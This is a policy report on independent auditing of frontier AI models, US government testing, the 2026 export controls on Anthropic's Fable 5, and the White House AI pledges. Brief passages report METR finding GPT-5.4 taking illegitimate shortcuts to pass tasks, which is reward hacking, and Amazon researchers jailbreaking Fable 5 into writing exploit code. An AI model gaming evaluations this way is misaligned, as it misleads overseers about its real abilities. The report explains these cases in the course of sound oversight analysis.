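A hospital choosing a model would learn from the AAL-1 report that the tested version had no obvious fault. An insurer could not use the report to set a premium, and California's attorney general could not tell from it whether the developer had followed its own framework. The AAL-2 report would show all three that the developer's claim was wrong and that an attack would take few resources, and it would give the attorney general a possible breach to investigate. But it would not reveal a second model that the developer had trained in secret, because AAL-2 auditors still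 assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them.

Outsiders might not see that much detail. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company would publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it is fair. They also want the report to state the assurance level and anything the auditors could not examine. Without that information, a reader who sees "no evidence" cannot tell whether the auditors made five attempts or sixty.

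Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluators examined. A company that uses a model to draft emails may need no outside evaluation, while one that uses the same model to screen job applicants may need a thorough one.

### Terms and methods for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), as did Brundage and several of his co-authors. As Brundage et al. describe the standard, evaluators' pay should not depend on the results, and evaluators should choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on access or publication. Brundage et al. also want independent watchdogs to report which assessments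 meet AEF-1. Those reports would show how widely evaluators have adopted it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took a looser approach in its August 2025 report. It distinguishes between outside assessors who check a developer's own tests, those who apply different methods, and those who supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Assessors who only fill a gap in the developer's team are more like contractors than independent reviewers. The Forum calls for independent judgement, but leaves developers to decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look. The report does not cover auditing, and it describes its contents as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", so a member company could not breach it.

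OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is stricter, but mainly about what evaluators should report. A score depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and retries. OpenAI says evaluators who claim to have measured the most a model can do should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user reasonably could. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they should call it a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, as in the invented example, because a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

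Reports should also explain how the evaluators looked for distortions, such as a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by taking illegitimate shortcuts. Not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

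OpenAI already applies some of this. It asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company has also applied the principles with CAISI, the US government's testing body, and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the playbook sets no terms for choosing or paying an evaluator, or for what happens when the company dislikes a finding. Its detailed requirements fall mostly on evaluators, so it would do little to stop a developer from hiring a lenient one.

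The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is narrower still because it covers only automated tests. The network's member governments have not made it compulsory. It recommends that evaluators compare automatic grading with human judgements on a sample of answers, and record every change they make to prompts or scoring. It does not cover how to interpret the results. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's members have not settled how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be.

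The guide builds on AI 800-2, a NIST document on automated tests. NIST is also working on a broader testing standard and has started to run tests itself. In July 2026 NIST (2026) described a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the models have not seen, so a high score cannot come from memorised answers. NIST has also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and given it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. This work may produce better tests, but a developer with something to hide can decline to join the testing programme.

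| Text | Independence and pay | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-2 audit | Gaps between working for a developer and auditing it; income from several clients; no shares for the lead auditor | Some internal workings, records and interviews | A summary that the auditor attests is fair |
| AEF-1 | Pay independent of results; conflicts disclosed | Limits disclosed | Restrictions disclosed |
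| Industry body's report | Independent judgement, but no binding terms | The developer decides | No binding terms |
| OpenAI's playbook | No terms | A Codex baseline; the model's reasoning where needed | The claim, system, budget, methods and validity checks |
| International guide | No section on either | No section on terms of access | The purpose of the test |

The strictest terms on independence come from people outside the frontier developers. The developers and governments have focused on test methods, which are easier to agree on because a better test does not by itself reduce anyone's control over the result.

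### Why a developer might agree to an audit early

Developers have more reason to worry about delayed launches, leaked trade secrets and bad findings than about the price of an audit. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, which is little for companies of this size. A careful developer that accepts the risks of an audit may also fall behind a rival that refuses. Brundage and colleagues therefore look for benefits that only audited companies would receive. Judging by Segerson and Miceli's model, such benefits would also draw in other firms.

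Insurance could give developers a reason to have their models audited. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they cannot estimate the risk. An audit would give them data, so they could offer better terms to the developer and to businesses that build on its model. Those businesses would then have a financial reason to prefer audited models. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's co-authors, has already proposed an underwriting standard along these lines.

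It is unclear how much insurance would help with the gravest risks. Brundage and colleagues think it suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing more powerful models. They also ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions. As long as it is unclear whether ordinary policies cover AI, developers have less reason to buy special cover and insurers less reason to ask for audits.

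Governments could also buy only from audited developers, much as Energy Star became a condition of sale to federal agencies. Brundage and colleagues propose the strongest requirements for health and defence, with a specified assurance level and accredited auditors. This would not influence developers that do not want government contracts. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, has not prioritized selling to outside customers.

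#### Accrediting and inspecting the auditors

Purchasing rules need some way to identify a competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. They also suggest training academics who already have many of the technical skills. California started on a version of this when it passed SB 813 in September 2026. The law lets an organisation become a state-designated "independent verification organisation" by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require any developer to hire one.

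California is therefore approving evaluators without requiring evaluations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

AI auditors may themselves need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed US companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing the conclusions. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government would have final approval of the body's standards, which would give a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 a fairly direct route to legal authority.

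### Whether developers can weaken the standard

A company that helps write the rules for its own audit can make them easy to pass. Other industries give some grounds for this worry. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a case where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that relied too much on self-certification.

AI developers are involved in much of the drafting. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) uses member firms' expertise to advise NIST on its testing standard. Google and Microsoft are founding members of the Appia Foundation, which writes specifications for AI systems. Nemko Digital, whose parent company is another founder, stresses that meeting these specifications is a technical result, not a legal status. That could change if a law or contract referred to them.

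A good reason to involve developers is that they know where tests go wrong. Following OpenAI's advice on harnesses and budgets would make most models look more capable, and so more dangerous, than a quick test would. A company that only wanted flattering results would be unlikely to give that advice. This reason applies to test methods but not to rules on who chooses the evaluator or who may publish, because there the developer's interest conflicts directly with the reader's.

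A developer can also weaken an evaluation through the access it grants, even if the standard stays the same. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. Developers usually grant that access under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

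In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. This could give the evaluators much deeper access than an AAL-1 audit requires, but they may be able to tell the public very little of what they learn. Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been tensions over publishing findings, and they worry that evaluation on the developers' terms will come to seem normal.

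#### Who pays the auditor

A rule that auditors' pay must not depend on the result addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid offending the client. An evaluator who charges no fee can also depend on a company for access. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations and research. It might reasonably fear losing these after a harsh report, whether or not that fear affects its work.

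Financial auditors limit their dependence on any one client by tracking its share of their income, usually against a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. This would be difficult in frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for frontier developers, each paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to keep to 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the benchmark might have to be higher for AI, although an auditor could also take on clients in other fields. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

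Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring its founding members together to provide the first money. Auditors would then no longer depend on fees from the company they were auditing. But someone other than the Forum would have to appoint them, because otherwise they would depend on all the developers instead of just one.

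Evaluators have commercial interests too. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could sell audits or insurance, and a rule requiring deeper audits would bring them business. Their cost estimates and claims about feasibility therefore need scrutiny, but this does not make the developers' terms any better. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries a substantial share of the seats on the board of the body that inspects auditors.

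Another check is research by people the developer did not choose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for those who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising in their terms of service not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts.

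Stating the assurance level in every report would also help, since buyers could then see when a developer had chosen a weak audit. But they would still have to understand what the level means. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors have never promised, and buyers could easily read too much into "AAL-1" as well.

A weak standard would do the most damage if a law made it the condition for a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

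## US government model testing, from voluntary agreements to export controls

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the federal government began testing frontier models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before and after release. The office is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline.

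### The testing agreements

Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the programme on 5 May 2026. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It had no statutory backing, so it could not demand a model or stop a release. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and says its British counterpart spends roughly ten times as much.

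President Biden's 2023 executive order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*), but the voluntary agreements continued.

### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it restricted to vetted organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used computer systems that human researchers had missed for decades. The White House then intervened in how Anthropic deployed the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law authorised the intervention. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so would have damaged its relationship with the administration.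 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

An executive order would have made this testing more formal. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft from May under which developers could volunteer their models for government review 90 days before release. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and slow American companies in their race with China.

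On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that cut the review to 30 days. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

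Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model. News reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer and the government could restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

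Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order names no statute as authority for the review, and a closing clause states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. As *Chokepoint State* argues, Trump could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute, so the disclaimer barely limited his power.

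The order also moved the most important decision away from CAISI, whose parent agency, NIST, is only one of the bodies consulted on the benchmark. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, though testing continued.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, has safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours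 trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also competes with it, then found a narrower technique. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary.

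At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit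 demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, which gives others something to check. The government published no technical evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards, while another had treated a weakness in them as an emergency. The two judgements could both be right, because safeguards that are strong overall can still have a dangerous weakness.

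#### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

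Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet is an export.

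Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This plausibly covers a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights. A customer who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and under a rule it issued in 2016, potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

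The department would probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* counters that engineers can likewise laboriously reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

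Rozenshtein also considered the theory that particular answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. This theory would more easily support blocking those answers than banning all foreign use. He found the government's authority plausible but uncertain, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which it had not traditionally covered.

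No court settled the question while the controls were in force. Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, did on 23 June. Legion argued, among other things, that Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of such importance, a doctrine that figured in the Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

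### The return of Fable 5 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

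Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, to supply staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a shared voluntary industry standard.

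OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. It had shown the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" on 8 July for a broad launch.

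OpenAI received a request, and no export order or other legal instrument is publicly known. But the company made its decision two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. A White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said they met the deadline. The administration did not publish the text. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

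The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

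Because the framework is secret, legislators cannot codify it, a court can hardly treat it as evidence of reasonable care, and developers outside the programme cannot adopt it. Legislators in California, by contrast, could copy the developers' safety frameworks because those were public.

### What participation bought Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the first two companies to accept government testing. It worked with officials for weeks on the approach behind the June order and let them test Fable's safeguards before launch. It then became the first developer to lose a model to export controls.

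The testing agreements gave developers little protection because, so far as is publicly known, the government promised nothing in return. By contrast, the European Commission told carmakers in writing when it would consider a law, and signatories to the EU's code get an accepted way to argue that they comply with the AI Act. CAISI could offer developers its technical opinion, but it had no say over the export-control bureau in its own department.

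A hypothetical example shows how much protection would have been worth. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and a developer that refuses review has a 50% chance of an 18-day shutdown. The expected loss is $90 million. If taking part cut the risk to 10%, the expected loss would fall to $18 million, a saving of $72 million. The developer should then accept a delay of up to about seven days, well short of the order's maximum of 30. If taking part left the risk unchanged, no delay would be worth accepting on these grounds. A longer review might still be worthwhile if it overlapped with testing the developer was already doing, or if a shutdown drove customers away permanently.

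Participation may have helped Anthropic get its models back, because CAISI already knew the model and could test the new filter quickly. This is speculation, since no frontier developer outside the programme has gone through the same thing to provide a comparison.

Anthropic's poor relations with the administration complicate the case further. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models, and a court had temporarily blocked the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

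The GPT-5.6 request weakens the theory that officials simply wanted to punish Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the request as settling whether Anthropic had been a special case. It settles this only partly, because OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got an order after its own. Officials might have treated Anthropic more gently if it had been on better terms with the Pentagon, or OpenAI more harshly if it had refused.

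The government used an old binding power, and Anthropic responded with a longer list of voluntary promises, less than three months before the White House pledge of September. Supporters of voluntary standards usually hope for the reverse order, in which voluntary cooperation leads to a binding rule, but Anthropic's early cooperation did not produce one.

### Licensing in practice or a voluntary programme

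The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, accepts that no single step amounted to licensing. Its argument rests on the steps taken together: the administration sets the standard that a model must meet, helps to decide who gets it early, and has effectively decided when the public can use it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar view in June, calling the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Lutnick's wording supports them. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

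The administration says the programme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this, since it creates no penalty for staying out. According to Sacks, the government used export controls as a last resort against one company over one flaw, which would make them more like a product recall than a licence. The government also lifted the controls once it was satisfied.

Licensing requires approval before release and penalises developers who go ahead without it. Neither case was full licensing, since OpenAI waited for approval without facing any known legal order, and the order Anthropic faced was for a model already on sale. Together, though, the cases give the next developer good reason to behave as if it needed a licence, so "voluntary" is a misleading description of the programme, though legally correct. The strength of that reason depends on whether the government would use export law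 again. Gizmodo cites a report that officials had been considering controlling AI models through export law for months before they did so.

Tillipman thinks the lasting pressure will come from federal purchasing. An agency could require government testing in a contract, or give a higher score to bidders whose models have gone through it. Her main precedent is FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Main contractors can also pass such conditions down to their suppliers, so a developer with no federal contract might still have to comply. This is still a forecast for frontier testing, but CAISI took a step towards it in March by agreeing to support evaluations for the platform where federal agencies try out AI systems.

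#### The case for review under a statute

Some critics of the June order think the government should be able to hold back a dangerous model. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is a good place to start because tests can show fairly objectively whether a model exploits a vulnerability. But a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates at first and later changes its mind.

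Rasser argues that the Amazon episode is a reason for a statute even if the government was right about the danger. A competitor's private report reached a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on it with no public record of independent validation. Critics warn that a formal review body would fall under the industry's influence. Rasser answers that a process that depends on one chief executive's access to one cabinet secretary is already more open to such influence. He also thinks that officials with more options could have asked for a patch, extra monitoring or narrower access before shutting a model down worldwide.

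Anthropic takes much the same view. It said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, and so before the restriction gave the company an added reason to want rules that also bind its rivals.

The *Chokepoint State* article is more sceptical, warning that leading developers could use a joint scheme with the government to shut out smaller competitors, and that making the scheme mandatory would entrench their exclusion. The risk is greatest if the incumbents help to choose the trusted partners, as the June order allows. A statute could give that choice to someone else, though the incumbents would lobby over it.

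### Existing powers compared with codification

The federal actions of 2026 and codified rules such as California's SB 53 both put legal pressure on developers, but they differ in ways that matter to a company deciding whether to cooperate.

| | Existing federal powers, as used in 2026 | Codification, as in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules | A classified benchmark, an unpublished framework and a private letter | A published statute, though each developer writes its own safety framework |
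| Court review | No enforceable rights under the June order; a customer's lawsuit against the export controls | The attorney general has to go to court to obtain a penalty |
| Equal treatment | An order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI | The same duties for every developer above the thresholds |
| Permanence | Controls lasting 18 days; an order that any president can rescind | In force until the legislature repeals it or Congress overrides it |
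| Power over a release | Two models offline within hours | None |

Tillipman accepts that the government has to hide its test questions, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But she objects to also hiding the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, because a company then can't tell in advance whether it has a problem or show afterwards that officials made a mistake.

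Export controls can also be challenged in court, as Legion's lawsuit shows, but a ruling may take months, which is little help to a developer losing revenue every day. HSF Kramer therefore suggests to its clients that negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation. This is probably sound advice for any one company, but if every company follows it, no court will test the government's theory that using a model is an export, and officials can use that theory again.

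The difference in permanence is the least clear-cut. Biden's reporting requirement ended in a day, while the testing agreements survived because both companies and officials still wanted them. An executive programme can also last if agencies build it into their purchasing, as they did with FedRAMP before Congress codified it, but developers cannot count on that. In a comment quoted by Paubox, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, said the Anthropic case showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

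SB 53 does better on the first four rows of the table partly because it is much less ambitious. California could not have withdrawn Fable 5 even if Amazon's researchers had found something catastrophic. A statute can grant stronger powers, as in the EU, where the European Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases and developers can read what those powers are before they launch.

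## Two White House pledges, 2023 and 2026

CAISI negotiated its testing agreements with one developer at a time. The White House has instead twice had a group of leading AI companies make the same public promises together. President Biden's administration secured the first pledge in 2023. President Trump announced the second, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Its six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge.

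Neither pledge has a penalty for breaking it. The companies that signed in 2023 expected regulation to replace their promises, while the 2026 text presents regulation only as a possibility.

### What companies promised in 2023

Two of the eight commitments made in 2023 were about safety. Companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more were about security. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four covered ways to identify AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

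Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledge in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company whose next model was less powerful than GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. When the September group joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Otherwise the commitments would have meant little for companies well behind the leaders.

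### How well the companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A company with good public evidence for three of these would score 75% on that commitment.

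For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They searched company blogs, technical reports and policies by hand and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four.

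Earlier signatories tended to score higher. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Early signing is therefore almost impossible to separate from being a leading developer in this sample. The most committed companies may have signed first, but leading developers publish more about their models, which raises their scores whatever their motives for signing.

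Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, the only one of the Forum's six members to do so. The other five members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged a little over 50%. The researchers point out that the promise was a poor fit for several signatories that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect.

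#### What a low score means

A zero on this rubric means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so it does not establish that the company broke its promise. The 17% partly reflects secrecy, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal how they guard their weights when those details could help a thief.

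The rubric could also score a company too highly. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so a company that described a safety practice well but carried it out badly could still get the point. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff raised months before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was long after the study's cut-off, so it does not contradict OpenAI's high score, but a search of a company's own publications would miss this kind of failure.

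The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. A developer that was already red-teaming its models in 2023 would receive full marks for continuing. The researchers suggested that signatories publish a report six months after signing on what they had done to fulfil each promise, partly so that outsiders could see what was new. They also wanted future pledges to define compliance precisely and to contain different commitments for different kinds of company.

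### What became of the rules that were meant to follow

Biden's October 2023 executive order made the promise to share information partly compulsory, but Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it. The commitments remained in place after the order ended because they were voluntary, which left a new president no rule to repeal.

It is unclear whether the commitments still apply. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act regulate some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its promises on those issues have lapsed. Nobody enforces the commitments, so no one has had to settle the question.

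The 2023 pledge is weak evidence that pledges lead to rules. The same administration secured the pledge and wrote the order, and it was already promising "decisive action to keep Americans safe" when it announced the pledge. It might well have issued the order even if no company had signed. The commitment on sharing information probably helped officials decide what to put in the order, much as safety frameworks helped California's legislators. However, the next president could cancel the order in a day.

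### The accord of 29 September 2026

In the summer before the second pledge, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Trump then invited technology executives to lunch at the White House, and six companies agreed to a one-page text. Its title matches the terminology of an executive order from the same day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

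The accord sets out four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends;
- staff inside the company with enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering systems they should not;
- outside evaluators who assess the company;
- an independent committee of the board that reviews reports on how well the controls are working.

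Under the accord, developers "should implement" these layers, which is weaker wording than in 2023, when companies wrote that they "commit." A signatory that did nothing could argue that it had not broken a promise. The accord also sets no minimum for any layer. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, give it no more access than a paying customer has, show a short summary to three friendly directors and claim to have all the outside scrutiny the accord calls for.

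The accord has one sentence on what comes next, which states that it may make sense to codify the steps over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu reads as a declaration that the job was done.

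The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it.

#### Who wrote it

Zuckerberg was the main author, according to Semafor and Politico reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped win over the other guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

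Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice a year earlier, but its stated objections to the code hardly apply to a page of recommendations that is not backed by any law.

The authorship may also explain why none of the accord's four layers concerns the pace of development, even though Amodei had been the industry's loudest advocate for slowing frontier development. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, so Huang had a commercial reason to prefer a text about internal controls. The text also had to be acceptable to the least willing guest if every guest was to sign it.

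#### Who did not sign

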